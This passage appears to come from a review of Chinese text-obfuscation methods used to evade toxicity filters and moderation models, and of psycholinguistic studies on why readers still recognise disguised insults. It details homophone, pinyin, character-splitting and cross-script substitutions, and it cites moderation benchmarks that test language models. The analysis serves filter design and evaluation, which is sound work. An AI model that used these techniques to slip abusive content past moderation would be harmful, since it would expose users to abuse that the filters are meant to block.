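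These differences probably come from what each group needed. Guo and colleagues labelled posts that people had written. Yang and colleagues used software to disguise the insults in about 2,500 existing posts by each of their methods, so they needed rules that would work on almost any word. Every Chinese word has a pinyin spelling and initials, but few contain a syllable that sounds like a digit. Keeping full pinyin and initials apart, as Yang and colleagues do, seems better for designing a filter, because initials are much more ambiguous and the models in their tests missed them more often.

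Neither collection shows how common each type is, since the researchers chose or generated the examples. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, provide some evidence from ordinary posts. They collected 239,880 Weibo posts about games, mainly otome games (romance games aimed at women), and used a language model to find the toxic ones. In the posts about otome games, they counted 4,013 different toxic expressions. Of these, 6.58% were letter abbreviations such as "sb", and 5.03%, such as 辣鸡, replaced characters with others that sound or look similar, or with symbols. The comparable figure for replacements on the English-language forum Reddit was 0.33%.

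In PCR-ToxiCN, by contrast, character replacements outnumber alphabet replacements by four to one. The two figures are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues counted each expression once, however often people used it, and only in posts that the model had already recognized as toxic. They also kept only words that appeared in both the post and the model's explanation of its verdict. If the post contained 辣鸡 but the explanation used 垃圾, the disguised word was not counted. Their percentages are therefore lower bounds, and swapped characters may be more common than they suggest.

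### Similarity as a graph

To detect a substitute, a program needs an exact rule for when two characters sound alike. Ma and colleagues define one with a graph, in which each point (node) is a Chinese character and lines (edges) connect characters. An edge joins two characters if they have the same pinyin, ignoring tones, or if their pinyin differs by one of the five accent confusions. Every character also has an edge to itself, because a writer may replace only part of a word.

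Some characters have more than one pronunciation, and two characters share an edge if any of their pronunciations match. For example, 省 can be pronounced shěng ("province") or xǐng ("reflect"), so it has an edge to 生 (shēng, "life") and another to 性 (xìng, "nature"). Because 生 and 性 do not sound alike and have no edge between them, a list of groups can't represent the rule, but a graph can.

The rule for words follows from the rule for characters. A string in a post matches a toxic word if it has the same number of characters and if an edge joins each character to the one in the same position in the toxic word. For 辣鸡 and 垃圾, the comparison goes as follows:

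1. Both have two characters.
2. 辣 (là) and 垃 (lā) are both "la" without tones, so they have an edge.
3. 鸡 (jī) and 圾 (jī) are both "ji", so they have an edge.

The rule therefore matches 辣鸡 to 垃圾, but it also matches 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") to 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll", someone who argues for the sake of it). Without tones, the two words differ only in the -n and -ng endings of their first syllables, which the rule treats as the same. A harmless comment that a hotel room is clean would then match an insult. Ma and colleagues therefore treat each match as only a candidate and use a language model to check whether the toxic word fits the sentence.

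The rule also misses substitutes that readers accept. 灰常 for 非常 swaps f for h, another regional confusion, but that pair is not among the rule's five. 阔以 doesn't match 可以 (kěyǐ, "can") because there is no edge between 阔 (kuò) and 可 (kě). 报吃 (bàochī, "newspaper eat") doesn't match 不好吃 (bù hǎochī, "not tasty") because it has two syllables instead of three. Letters and digits are not nodes at all, and even if a program first turned 3 into 三 (sān), it would find no edge to 傻 (shǎ). The rule also uses Mandarin pronunciations, but Wan and colleagues found 金厚呷 (jīn hòu xiá) written for the Taiwanese pronunciation of "really delicious".

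An alternative is to measure similarity by degree. Wan and colleagues write both expressions in pinyin with numbers for the tones, then count the changes needed to turn one into the other:

Error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ length of the original

Changing the pinyin of 可以 (ke3 yi3) to that of 阔以 (kuo4 yi3) takes three edits. The original pinyin has seven characters, counting the tone numbers and the space, so the rate is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. 辣鸡 (la4 ji1) is one edit from 垃圾 (la1 ji1), or 14%, and 灰常 is 18% from 非常. But the harmless word 干净 is only 27% from 杠精, so any cutoff loose enough to catch 阔以 would also catch 干净. Sound alone does not separate disguised words from harmless ones, whether the measure is an edge or a percentage.

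### How many spellings a list would need

The operator of a keyword filter must list every spelling separately, and the number of spellings depends on how many characters share each syllable. If a writer can write the first character of a two-character word in *m* ways and the second in *n* ways, including the originals, the word has *m* × *n* − 1 disguised spellings.

Suppose a writer disguising 垃圾 considers only a few common characters. Ignoring tones, 拉, 啦, 喇, 腊, 蜡 and 辣 can replace 垃 ("la"), and 鸡, 机, 基, 积, 级, 急, 几 and 记 can replace 圾 ("ji"). Of these, 拉 is an exact homophone of 垃, and 鸡, 机, 基 and 积 are exact homophones of 圾. In an accent that mixes up n and l, 拿, 哪, 那 and 纳 ("na") can also replace 垃. The writer can also replace either character with its full pinyin or its initial.

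| Substitutes allowed | Ways to write 垃 | Ways to write 圾 | Disguised spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact homophones only | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Tone changes as well | 7 | 9 | 62 |
| The n and l swap as well | 11 | 9 | 98 |
| Pinyin and initials as well | 13 | 11 | 142 |

A short selection of characters already gives 142 entries for one mild insult. Ma and colleagues' graphs give an idea of the full range. The one for their main collection of posts has 3,613 characters and 141,683 edges, or about 39 edges per character. (If that total counts each pair only once, a typical character has nearly twice as many neighbours.) With 39 choices in each position, a two-character word has 39 × 39 = 1,521 spellings, including the original. If all 387 entries in the accompanying list of toxic words had two characters, a filter would need nearly 590,000 strings to cover them. A larger graph of 20,992 characters,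 many of them rare, has about 212 edges per character, which would give about 45,000 spellings for each two-character word.

These figures are averages, and some characters have far fewer homophones. 给 (gěi, "give") has almost none, so a writer who wants to disguise it by sound must use letters or a character that sounds only similar. Most of the possible spellings would also be useless, because readers would not recognize a word made of two obscure characters. In practice, people probably settle on a handful of spellings, which an operator can list. But when the filter blocks one, the writer can pick another from the same keyboard menu.

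A filter that listed every spelling would also flag a lot of ordinary text. The 98 spellings in the table's third row include 那几 (nàjǐ), which occurs in everyday phrases such as 那几天 ("those few days"). Programs that compare pronunciations don't need the list, but a program that treats n and l as the same will still match 那几天 to "rubbish".

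## Replacing characters by shape

Writers can also disguise a word by changing how it looks, either by using similar-looking characters or by writing a character's components separately. For example, splitting both characters of 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish") into their left and right halves gives 土立土及. Read aloud, this is tǔ lì tǔ jí, which means nothing, but readers recognize the insult by seeing each pair of halves as one character.

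### Similar characters, missing components and splitting

Some substitutes differ from the original by only a few strokes. Yang and colleagues give the example of 此 (cǐ, "this") for 比 (bǐ, "compare"). The same resemblance also causes mistakes. *DISC* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a study of automatic spelling correction, quotes a sentence that tells someone to enter a shopping centre through its 人口 (rénkǒu, "population") instead of its 入口 (rùkǒu, "entrance").

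Other substitutes keep one component and drop or change the rest. Yang and colleagues drop the left side of 池 (chí, "pond") to leave 也 (yě, "also"), which readers can still understand in a sentence about clear water. Zhang lists 果 (guǒ, "fruit") for 裸 (luǒ, "naked") among the spellings people use to avoid censors. Dropping 土 from both characters of 垃圾 leaves 立及, though readers would probably need context to recognize it. Changing the component instead could turn 垃 into 位 (wèi, "position"), which looks similar but sounds different.

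Character splitting keeps all the components. Zhang's example is 枪 (qiāng, "gun"), which users write as 木仓. Some characters split into three, such as 树 (shù, "tree"), which becomes 木又寸. Splitting works best when the components stand side by side. *MTTM* (2023), which describes a method for testing moderation software, gives 女子 for 好 (hǎo, "good") and 亡心 for 忘 (wàng, "forget"). In 忘, 亡 sits on top of 心, so the split version looks less like the original. The proportions also change. According to *The ND250 indexes a visual–orthographic familiarity effect in visual word recognition*, components are usually short and wide in characters arranged from top to bottom, such as the 女 in 要.

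Splitting a word's characters produces far fewer spellings than respelling it by sound. A writer can split the first character of 垃圾, the second or both, which gives three spellings. But splitting also adds characters, so Ma and colleagues' word-matching rule, which requires equal lengths, could not link 土立土及 to 垃圾. A program could try to rejoin the halves, but some pairs are ordinary words. 女子, the split form of 好 ("good"), also means "woman", so automatic rejoining would turn 女子篮球 ("women's basketball") into 好篮球 ("good basketball").

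### Traditional characters and symbols from other scripts

A writer who normally uses simplified characters can switch to the traditional form, such as 樂 for 乐 (lè, "happy"). Yang and colleagues class this as a visual method, but the two forms often look quite different. For example, 樂 has fifteen strokes, ten more than 乐. Across the 40 pairs sampled in *Transfer of the left-side bias effect in perceptual expertise*, the traditional forms average 13.95 strokes and the simplified ones 8.13. Readers recognize 樂 because they have learned that it is the same character as 乐.

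Replacing simplified characters with traditional ones is the easiest method to undo, because a program can convert them back before it checks the word list. The method also leaves words such as 垃圾 unchanged, because they look the same in both scripts. Including these words in a set of test sentences would make a filter look better than it is.

Cross-script substitution replaces a character or component with a similar-looking symbol from another script. Japanese katakana, a set of symbols for syllables, is a convenient source because its symbols developed from parts of Chinese characters. The katakana カ (ka) even comes from the left half of 加 (jiā, "add"). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, a test of how well language models moderate Chinese posts with altered characters, give these examples:

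| Character | Split into components | With Japanese symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 加 (jiā, "add") | 力口 | カロ |
| 滩 (tān, "beach") | 氵又隹 | ミヌ隹 |
| 咐 (fù, "instruct") | 口亻寸 | ロイす |

Latin letters and punctuation can also replace characters they resemble. In one altered sentence, a J between two dots stands for 小 (xiǎo, "small"). Flagging stray Japanese symbols in Chinese posts would also catch decorative uses, such as の for the particle 的. Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing as harmful in itself.

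### Sound and shape together

Some substitutes both look and sound like the original, which gives readers two clues to it. For example, when someone writes 拉圾 for 垃圾, the substitute 拉 (lā, "pull") is pronounced exactly like 垃 and also contains 立, the component that hints at the sound.

Pairs of characters that look and sound alike are common because most Chinese characters combine a meaning component with a sound component. *Role of Structure and Component in Judgments of Visual Similarity* (Yeh and Li, 2002) cites an estimate of more than 80%. In the simplified script, though, the sound component gives the right pronunciation for less than 40% of characters. Qiao and colleagues also cite an older finding that 83% of Chinese spelling errors involve similar sounds and 48% involve similar shapes, so at least 31% must involve both.

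The overlap makes some examples hard to classify. Yang and colleagues' example of visual similarity is 谱言喃, which stands for 普信男 (pǔxìnnán), an insult for a man who thinks too highly of himself. The post they started from already had 楠 (nán, a kind of tree) in place of 男 (nán, "man").

| Starting character | Substitute | Change in shape | Change in sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 普 (pǔ) | 谱 (pǔ) | Adds a component | None |
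| 信 (xìn) | 言 (yán) | Drops a component | Large |
| 楠 (nán) | 喃 (nán) | Changes a component | None |

Two of the three substitutes are therefore also exact homophones. A model could recognize the insult by sound, shape or both, so its score on such examples would not measure only its ability to recognize similar shapes.

Writers can also apply the methods one after the other. Replacing 垃圾 by sound gives 辣鸡, and splitting 鸡 then gives 辣又鸟. *SinoGlyphBench* has a similar case, 傻木不. Joining the last two characters gives 傻杯 (shǎbēi, "silly cup"), which is itself a sound-based substitute for a coarser insult.

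### Shuffled characters and emoji

Yang and colleagues class two further methods separately as semantic, because they rely on meaning. The first, shuffling, changes the order of the characters. In one of their sentences, 任何舔狗 ("any simp", someone who fawns over a person who isn't interested) becomes 任舔何狗. The characters keep their shapes and sounds, but the string 舔狗 no longer appears, so a keyword filter misses it. Writing 圾垃 for 垃圾 would have the same effect. A filter could ignore the order of characters, but it would then treat 上海 (Shànghǎi, "Shanghai") and 海上 (hǎishàng, "at sea") as the same word.

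The second method is to replace characters with emoji. For instance, a skull can replace 杀 (shā, "kill") in 杀人 (shārén, "kill a person"). This example relies on meaning, because the skull suggests death. But Yang and colleagues also describe emoji substitutes as relying on similar looks or sounds, which fits poorly with a semantic class. The emoji for 辣鸡 in Google Maps reviews, for example, rely on sound. A filter has to match the skull by meaning and 辣鸡 by sound, so a single class for emoji is not much help in designing one.

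### What makes two characters look alike

Two characters can share a component, similar strokes or a layout, which is the arrangement of the components, such as left to right, top to bottom or one enclosing another. *The Processing of Visual and Phonological Configurations* points out that characters can look alike without sharing a component. Its example is 品 (pǐn, "grade") and 晶 (jīng, "crystal"), which both have three boxes arranged in a triangle.

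Yeh and Li asked 40 Taiwanese students to sort 30 characters into piles by shape. The students mostly sorted by layout. Afterwards, 36 said they had used the left-to-right arrangement as a criterion, while only nine mentioned a shared meaning component and nine a shared sound component.

In a second experiment, 14 students looked for one character among copies of another. The more alike two characters are, the harder this is. The table gives the results for 24 characters on the screen, when the target was present and the shared component, if any, was the sound component:

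| The other characters had | Average time to find the target | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same layout, shared component | 1.36 seconds | 44% |
| Same layout, no shared component | 1.01 seconds | 13% |
| Different layout, shared component | 1.01 seconds | 14% |
| Different layout, no shared component | 0.85 seconds | 4% |

Characters that shared both a layout and a sound component were much harder to tell apart than characters that shared only one. When characters shared a meaning component instead, a different layout removed nearly all the difficulty. The experiment used only eight pairs of characters, so the size of these effects may differ for others. But the results suggest that 拉 is a good visual substitute for 垃, because it has the same layout and keeps 立 on the right.

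Zhou and Corter (2024), in *Modeling the Visual Similarity of Chinese Characters Across Expertise Groups*, repeated the sorting task with 16 of the characters, including 偌, 惹 and 匿, which all contain 若 but have different layouts. The 22 native readers again sorted mainly by layout. Zhou and Corter also tried 19 computer measures of similarity. Of the 14 that compared the characters' pixels, 12 correlated with the judgments of people who knew no Chinese, but none of the 19 correlated significantly with those of native readers. Simple image comparison may therefore be a poor way to predict which characters Chinese readers find similar.

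The best measure of similarity may also depend on the purpose. *Distance maps between Japanese kanji characters based on hierarchical optimal transport* (2023) describes earlier tests on kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese. The measure that best matched people's ratings overall counted shared components but treated characters with different layouts as completely dissimilar. Comparing strokes worked less well overall but much better for finding very similar pairs, the kind a writer would want for a disguise. *ROSE* (2026), a test of image-reading models that uses hand-collected groups of confusable Chinese characters, notes that a pair can look more or less alike in different fonts.

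### Similarity lists and splitting dictionaries

A text filter sees none of this, because it receives only the characters' code numbers. These are the Unicode numbers for 加 and two of its disguised forms:

| Form | Unicode numbers |
|---|---|
| 加 | 21152 |
| 力口 | 21147, 21475 |
| カロ | 12459, 12525 |

The last two forms look almost the same on a screen but have no Unicode numbers in common. The number for 加 is five places after that of 力, the component it is listed under in dictionaries, but doesn't show that 加 also contains 口. The numbers for 垃 and 拉 are 2,886 places apart, though the characters look alike. Information about shape has to come from a separate source. In Taiwan's official character database, CNS11643, the *Word Information* page for 开 (kāi, "open") lists the Unicode number in one field and the components, 一 and 廾, and the stroke order in others.

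One such source is a confusion set, a list of characters that people easily mistake for each other. *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025), a survey, notes that these sets are quick to use but have limited coverage and adapt poorly. Qiao and colleagues describe one with about 5,000 characters and 19,000 pairs. Its makers found look-alikes by running text-recognition software on distorted images of characters, and sound-alikes by using speech recognition. Qiao and colleagues object that such a list has no clear rule for which pairs to include and doesn't show which confusions are more likely.

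They instead calculate how similar two characters are by averaging four measures of shape. One compares the characters' four-corner codes, an old dictionary index with one digit for the shape at each corner of a character. The codes for 木 (mù, "tree") and 本 (běn, "root") are 4090 and 5023. Only the second digit matches, so this measure gives 25%, although the characters differ by a single stroke. Another measure divides the length of the longest sequence of strokes that both characters share by the number of strokes in the character with more strokes. 本 is written with the four strokes of 木 followed by a fifth, so this measure gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

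*GUIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the short-video company Kuaishou's system for correcting search queries. The system draws each character, uses a vision model to turn the picture into a list of numbers, and groups characters with similar lists. This links pairs such as 狍 (páo, "roe deer") and 狗 (gǒu, "dog"). Used alone, the look-alike groups caught about 80% of the misspelled queries in a Kuaishou test set, but only 13% of the corrections were right. Adding groups of sound-alikes raised these figures to 85% and 67%. Typing errors in search queries come mostly from confusing characters that sound alike, so the balance between shape and sound may be different for deliberate disguises.

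Replacing characters with look-alikes from other scripts requires lists that go beyond Chinese characters, such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes. For *ShamFinder* (2019), a project on deceptive web addresses, researchers asked people to rate 30 pairs from that list, each a Latin letter and a look-alike. The median rating was "confusing", but people found a few pairs "very distinct", so a list of look-alikes can include some that readers can easily tell apart.

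Programs can split characters using a dictionary of components, such as kfcd's *漢語拆字字典* ("Chinese character-splitting dictionary", 2015). *Hanzi Chaizi* (Kong, 2018) provides a small program that looks up characters in this dictionary and returns, for example, 夕 and 口 for 名 (míng, "name"). Some characters have no split. Others, such as 表 (biǎo, "table"), contain a part with no standard Unicode number, so the program uses a private code that an ordinary font may not display. A writer could not easily type that part either.

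### How Wang and colleagues chose their altered characters

A dictionary can supply splits that no reader would understand. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 小肚鸡肠 (xiǎo dù jī cháng, "narrow-minded", literally "small belly, chicken guts"). An ordinary split gives 小月土又鸟肠, which readers can still put back together. It breaks 肚 into 月土 and 鸡 into 又鸟, and leaves 小 and 肠 whole.

A more extreme version also breaks 肠 into 月, 弓 and smaller fragments, and Wang and colleagues judge that readers would then struggle to identify the phrase. Splitting works only if readers recognize the pieces as parts of the original character. The right half of 肠 is not a character in everyday use, so writers have no familiar character to use for it. 弓 ("bow") is familiar, but it isn't a component of 肠 and points readers to the wrong character.

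Wang and colleagues therefore compiled their catalogue of altered characters by hand. It covers splitting and cross-script substitution, and they kept a form only if they could still recognize the source character by sight. In a separate check, two annotators saw 572 forms without any context and identified the source characters about 99% of the time. This check matters because a form may be easier to read for someone who already knows its source.

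They then applied the catalogue to 980 posts from three existing collections, including PCR-ToxiCN and the one by Yang and colleagues. Characters without an entry stayed unchanged. In 哪来的傻杯 ("where did this silly cup come from?"), for instance, 哪 became 口那 and 杯 became 木不, but 傻 stayed whole.

The catalogue excludes unreadable forms because the aim was to test whether models miss insults that people can see. If readers can't recover an insult either, a model that passes the post as harmless has not failed in the same way. The catalogue therefore doesn't show how often writers alter a word so much that readers can't recognize it.

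Yang and colleagues instead had native speakers rate the readability of each computer-generated sentence from 1 to 5, and discarded those that scored below 3. A badly altered character could pass this check if the rest of the sentence made the word obvious, whereas each form in the catalogue has to be recognizable without context.

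## Why readers still recover the intended word

Someone who takes 你真辣鸡 ("you're really spicy chicken") as an insult has to get from two characters about food to 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"). The usual explanation combines four claims about reading:

- Silent reading activates the sounds of words, so 辣鸡 (làjī) brings 垃圾 to mind.
- Readers recognize characters by their components and overall shape, so they can see 土立 as 垃.
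- Readers use the context to predict what comes next, and "you're really" rarely leads to a dish.
- Readers who have met a substitute many times know what it means without working it out.

Psychologists have tested all four claims, mostly on students reading harmless words, and found some support for each. But sound seems to help readers less than shape does, and to take effect later, which is surprising given how popular homophones are.

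### Sound in silent reading

A silent reader could in principle get from a character to its meaning without using its sound. Psychologists disagree about how much readers rely on sound.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *An ERP Study on the Role of Phonological Processing in Reading*, recorded the brain activity of 24 students with scalp electrodes. The students saw a two-character word for 0.14 seconds and, after a short pause, a second word. They then judged whether the two were related in meaning. Some pairs were homophones with unrelated meanings, so their shared sound was irrelevant to the answer.

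The sound still affected the students. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the electrodes pick up a negative wave called the N400, which tends to be smaller when the previous word has made the new one easier to process. The N400 was smaller for homophones than for pairs with nothing in common. With rare words, the students also answered faster after a homophone (419 milliseconds against 489), but with common words there was hardly any difference (371 against 380).

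This effect came fairly late. Homophones made no difference to an earlier wave, between 160 and 280 milliseconds in this experiment, that researchers often treat as a sign of early sound processing. In a second task, the students judged whether two words sounded the same, and they were slower when the words were related in meaning (335 milliseconds against 309). The researchers conclude that readers activate meaning no later than sound. If so, someone who has never seen 辣鸡 used as an insult probably thinks of food at least as early as they think of the similar-sounding word.

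All the students did both tasks, so judging sounds in one block may have made them more alert to homophones in the next. The paper also describes an experiment that found no effect of sound. Participants responded to the colour of a character and tried to ignore its meaning. The character for "red" in green ink produced a sign of conflict in the brain recordings, but its exact homophone 洪 (hóng, "flood") did not. So silent reading can activate sound, but not always strongly enough to bring a homophone to mind.

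### Errors that sound right and errors that look right

Eye-tracking is a more natural test, because people read whole sentences while a camera records how long they look at each word. In *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 32 students 64 test sentences mixed with 64 fillers. Each test sentence contained a two-character word whose first character was either correct or wrong in one of three ways. In one sentence, a woman picks out a necklace, 项链 (xiàngliàn), for her mother. The 项 could be missing a stroke or be replaced by the look-alike 顶 (dǐng, "top") or the homophone 像 (xiàng, "like"). Each replacement character resembled the original in shape or sound, but not both. The researchers did not warn the students about errors.

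| First character of the word | First look at the word | Total time on the word | Time on the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (项链) | 236 ms | 336 ms | 2,581 ms |
| Missing a stroke | 254 ms | 415 ms | 2,679 ms |
| Look-alike (顶链) | 257 ms | 553 ms | 2,914 ms |
| Homophone (像链) | 274 ms | 603 ms | 3,021 ms |

The homophones slowed reading the most on every measure of time. Look-alikes and characters with missing strokes slowed the students about equally at first, but the students spent much longer in total on the look-alikes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the look-alikes' wrong pronunciation began to interfere later in reading, and acknowledge that their wrong meaning could have interfered too.

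The students spent 79% longer on a word when a homophone replaced it, and 17% longer on the sentence. This counts against the claim that homophones are as easy to read as the correct spelling, but the extra time was less than half a second per sentence, which would hardly bother someone reading comments. The students also answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly. This is only weak evidence that they recovered the right word, because questions followed just a third of the sentences and tested general comprehension.

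The experiment was also a hard test for homophones. People who saw only the start of a sentence guessed the next word correctly 2.2% of the time, so the context gave almost no help. Nobody uses the combination 像链, whereas many readers already know 辣鸡.

The experiment also had no condition in which the character was wrong in both sound and shape. Without one, it can show that a shared sound helps less than a shared shape, but it can't rule out that a shared sound helps. Earlier experiments suggest that it does, but late. Luo, Wu and Jiao (2018), in *Parafoveal Processing in Chinese Sentence Reading*, describe an experiment in Cantonese in which homophones affected the total time on the word but not the first look. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which readers coped better with homophones than with other wrong characters, again only at a later stage, though some of those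 homophones also looked like the right character.

People probably work out the word behind an unfamiliar homophone by noticing that the text makes no sense, then sounding it out until they find a word that fits. This takes a little longer than recognizing a look-alike, but someone reading a comment has time to do it.

### Components seen in advance

A substitute can also share both a sound and a component with the original. Luo and colleagues tested this combination using the information readers pick up about the next character before they look at it directly. Their software showed a different character in the target's place until the reader's eyes crossed an invisible line, then switched to the target. If the first character helps, the reader spends less time on the target.

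In a sentence about Tiananmen Square, the target was the 京 (jīng) of 北京 (Běijīng, "Beijing"). The table shows the four kinds of character that the 24 students might glimpse first, with average times across all 40 sentences. The last column covers the time until the student's eyes left the word.

| Character glimpsed | Contains 京 | Sounds like 京 | First look | Time before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
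| 惊 (jīng, "scare") | Yes | Yes | 248 ms | 399 ms |
| 凉 (liáng, "cool") | Yes | No | 274 ms | 412 ms |
| 睛 (jīng, "eye") | No | Yes | 274 ms | 457 ms |
| 犹 (yóu, "as if") | No | No | 286 ms | 458 ms |

Only characters like 惊, which share both the component and the sound, reliably shortened the first look. By the time the students moved on, characters like 凉, which share the component but not the sound, had also helped, but homophones without the component had not. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the 凉 type with characters that shared the component and the rhyme but began with a different consonant. These didn't reliably shorten the first look either.

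Readers therefore seem to use components, and they use a component's sound most readily when it matches the sound of the whole character. In the disguised insult 谱言喃, for example, 谱 (pǔ) contains the character it replaces, 普 (pǔ). But the students saw the substitute only briefly before reading the correct character, while readers of a disguised word can look at the substitute for as long as they like but aren't shown the correct character. The experiment also didn't include split characters such as 土立, which readers have to put back together.

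### Characters in the wrong order

Shuffling 垃圾 into 圾垃 keeps both characters intact, and readers seem to tolerate that kind of change well. *The Character Position Encoding of Parafoveal Semantic Previews Is Flexible* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 60 students each, that used the same glimpsing method. A glimpse of 领带 (lǐngdài, "necktie") should make the related word 西装 (xīzhuāng, "suit") easier to read than a glimpse of an unrelated word would. The experiments tested whether reversing the characters to give 带领 (dàilǐng, "lead") would remove that benefit.

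Reversing the characters did not remove the advantage in the first look at the target, which lasted 318 milliseconds after words like 领带 (lǐngdài, "necktie"), 316 after reversed forms like 带领 (dàilǐng, "lead") and 329 after unrelated words. The reversed forms had no advantage over unrelated words in the total time before the eyes moved on, perhaps because a word like "lead" has a competing meaning of its own. In the second experiment, the reversed forms were not words at all, such as 满饱, which is 饱满 (bǎomǎn, "plump") backwards. These shortened both the first look (236 milliseconds against 251) and the total time before the eyes moved on (257 against 280).

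Readers can apparently understand a two-character word even when its characters are in the wrong order. This may not hold for every shuffled insult. For example, 任舔何狗 is a reordering of 任何舔狗 ("any simp") that splits two words at once.

### Help from the context

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The graded predictive pre-activation in Chinese sentence reading*, measured how much a predictable context speeds up reading. In one of their 48 sets of sentences, a woman walks gracefully down a runway, and the text calls her either a model or a girl. A separate group, asked to fill in the missing word, chose the expected one 75% of the time on average and the other 2% of the time. The 44 students in the main experiment spent 251 milliseconds on the expected words before moving on, and 272 on the unexpected ones.

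The unexpected words took readers no longer than the same words did in a context that pointed to no particular word (274 milliseconds). The researchers take this to mean that readers prepare for several possible words at once, so they have no single firm guess to abandon. Someone who reads 你真 ("you're really") in a quarrel may likewise have several insults partly in mind and only need to match 辣鸡 to one of them. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used only real, correctly spelled words.

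Context also matters after the reader has seen the disguised word. In 你真辣鸡, the literal meaning of 辣鸡, "spicy chicken", is absurd, so the reader looks for another. In a restaurant review, the literal meaning makes sense, and a reader could miss the insult. Context is even more important for ambiguous pinyin initials such as "sr".

### Repeated exposure

*Does Net-Speak Experience Interfere With the Processing of Standard Words?* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2020) surveyed 105 pupils at a secondary school in Hunan on how well they knew 100 internet words. It then compared the 30 with the most experience and the 30 with the least, all aged 14 to 16. Each pupil saw 40 internet words, 40 standard words and 80 invented ones, and pressed a key for those that meant something.

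The experienced pupils recognized 98.4% of the internet words and the others 94.5%, while both groups recognized nearly 99% of the standard words. The experienced pupils were 41 milliseconds faster on the internet words, but they were also 42 milliseconds faster on the standard words, so the difference in speed may have nothing to do with internet slang. Chen and colleagues had not tested the pupils' language skills beforehand and acknowledge that the groups may have differed. Even the experienced pupils took 33 milliseconds longer to recognize an internet word than a standard one.

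A second experiment used familiar words that have gained another meaning online, which is closer to the case of 辣鸡. One was 草根 (cǎogēn), which traditionally means the roots of grass but online means a person at the bottom of society. Another 60 pupils saw each word followed by a related one, and decided which of the two meanings the related word fitted. The experienced pupils answered faster for the online meaning (730 milliseconds against 766), and the others showed no such difference. This suggests that regular users reach the online meaning directly, but the evidence is thin because the contrast between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

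If 辣鸡 works the same way, people who see it every day no longer need to sound it out, which would explain why they can read it quickly even though unfamiliar homophones slow people down. It can't explain how people understand a new substitute the first time they see it.

### Ratings of disguised insults

Yang and colleagues tested disguised insults directly. The four native speakers who rated the computer-altered posts in their collection, CNTP, gave an average score of 3.94 out of 5 for readability, with clear differences between the methods:

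| Method | Average readability |
|---|---|
| Traditional characters | 4.5 |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 |
| Homophones | 4.2 |
| Emoji | 3.9 |
| Shuffled characters | 3.8 |
| Similar-looking characters | 3.7 |
| Character splitting | 3.5 |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 |

The score for full pinyin is good evidence that people can recover a word from its sound, because pinyin looks nothing like the original characters. Yang and colleagues' examples even leave out the tones. Initials give the reader much less information.

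Homophones scored higher than look-alikes, the reverse of the order in the eye-tracking experiment. One likely reason is that the annotators judged whether they could understand a sentence, not how fast they could read it. The look-alikes in CNTP can also be rougher than 顶 for 项. In 谱言喃, for example, all three characters differ from the original, 普信男, and the middle one is only the right half of 信. Some of the homophones also resemble the originals. When 外挂列早 replaces 歪瓜裂枣, the substitute 列 is the top half of 裂. Together, the two studies suggest that homophones are usually easy to understand but slow to read when they are unfamiliar and look nothing like the original.

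The ratings may be somewhat high. All four annotators had university degrees, two in literature and two in engineering. They also checked whether the software had picked out the right insult in the original posts, so they may have known what to look for. On average, the software altered only 28% of the characters in a sentence, which left plenty of context.

Discarding the sentences that scored below 3 probably had little effect on the average. Applying eight methods to 2,533 posts gives 20,264 sentences, of which 20,087 are in the final collection. Even if the other 177 had all scored 1, including them would lower the average only to about 3.91.

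### Recovering single characters

For *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang and colleagues tested whether readers could identify the right character, which a rating doesn't show. They altered single characters by splitting or cross-script substitution, then showed two undergraduates 572 altered forms without context and asked them to name the original characters. The students got 99.13% of the 1,144 answers right, which works out to ten mistakes, and they never both missed the same form.

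They recovered 99.08% of the split characters and 100% of the cross-script ones. The overall figure is so close to the figure for splitting that there can't have been many cross-script forms. If *x* is their share of the total, then:

100*x* + 99.08(1 − *x*) = 99.13

This gives *x* ≈ 0.05, or about one form in twenty. The perfect score for cross-script substitution therefore rests on roughly 28 forms.

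A separate comparison provides more evidence that readers accept cross-script forms. Two undergraduates compared split and cross-script versions of the same text in 200 pairs and said which they preferred. The cross-script version was preferred in 148 pairs and the split version in 20, with no clear preference in the other 32. The students agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

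The 99% recovery rate applies only to forms the researchers could already recognize. Recovering the characters may also not be enough, since a reader who reconstructs 傻杯 ("silly cup") still has to recognize the coarser insult it stands for.

Even readers who recover the words may disagree about whether a post is abusive. When two annotators sorted the 980 source posts of *SinoGlyphBench* into four categories, including abusive and benign, their agreement was only 0.33 on the same scale.

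### Recovering words in whole posts

In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert tested whether native readers could recover replaced words in whole posts. They used software to replace the sensitive words in 608 posts that Weibo had censored with homophones. They hired 22 readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and told them to expect homophones. Three people read each post, which gave 1,824 readings. Each time, the reader had to identify the replaced words, guess the originals and say whether the post was hard to understand.

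| Result | Share of readings |
|---|---|
| Reader reported no difficulty | 97.15% |
| Reader found at least half of the replaced words | 65.79% |
| Reader found all of the replaced words | 33.83% |
| Reader guessed at least half of the original words | 59.81% |
| Reader guessed all of the original words | 29.55% |

For 605 of the 608 posts, most of the readers reported no difficulty. The paper bases its headline claim that a majority of readers understood 99% of the posts on these reports. But the readers guessed all the original words less than a third of the time, even though the researchers accepted answers that contained only part of the word.

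Both results may be right, because a reader can follow the gist of a post without identifying every word. Paid readers may also have said a post was clear because they wanted to move on. The self-reports still carry some information, since readers who guessed fewer of the original words were more likely to report difficulty.

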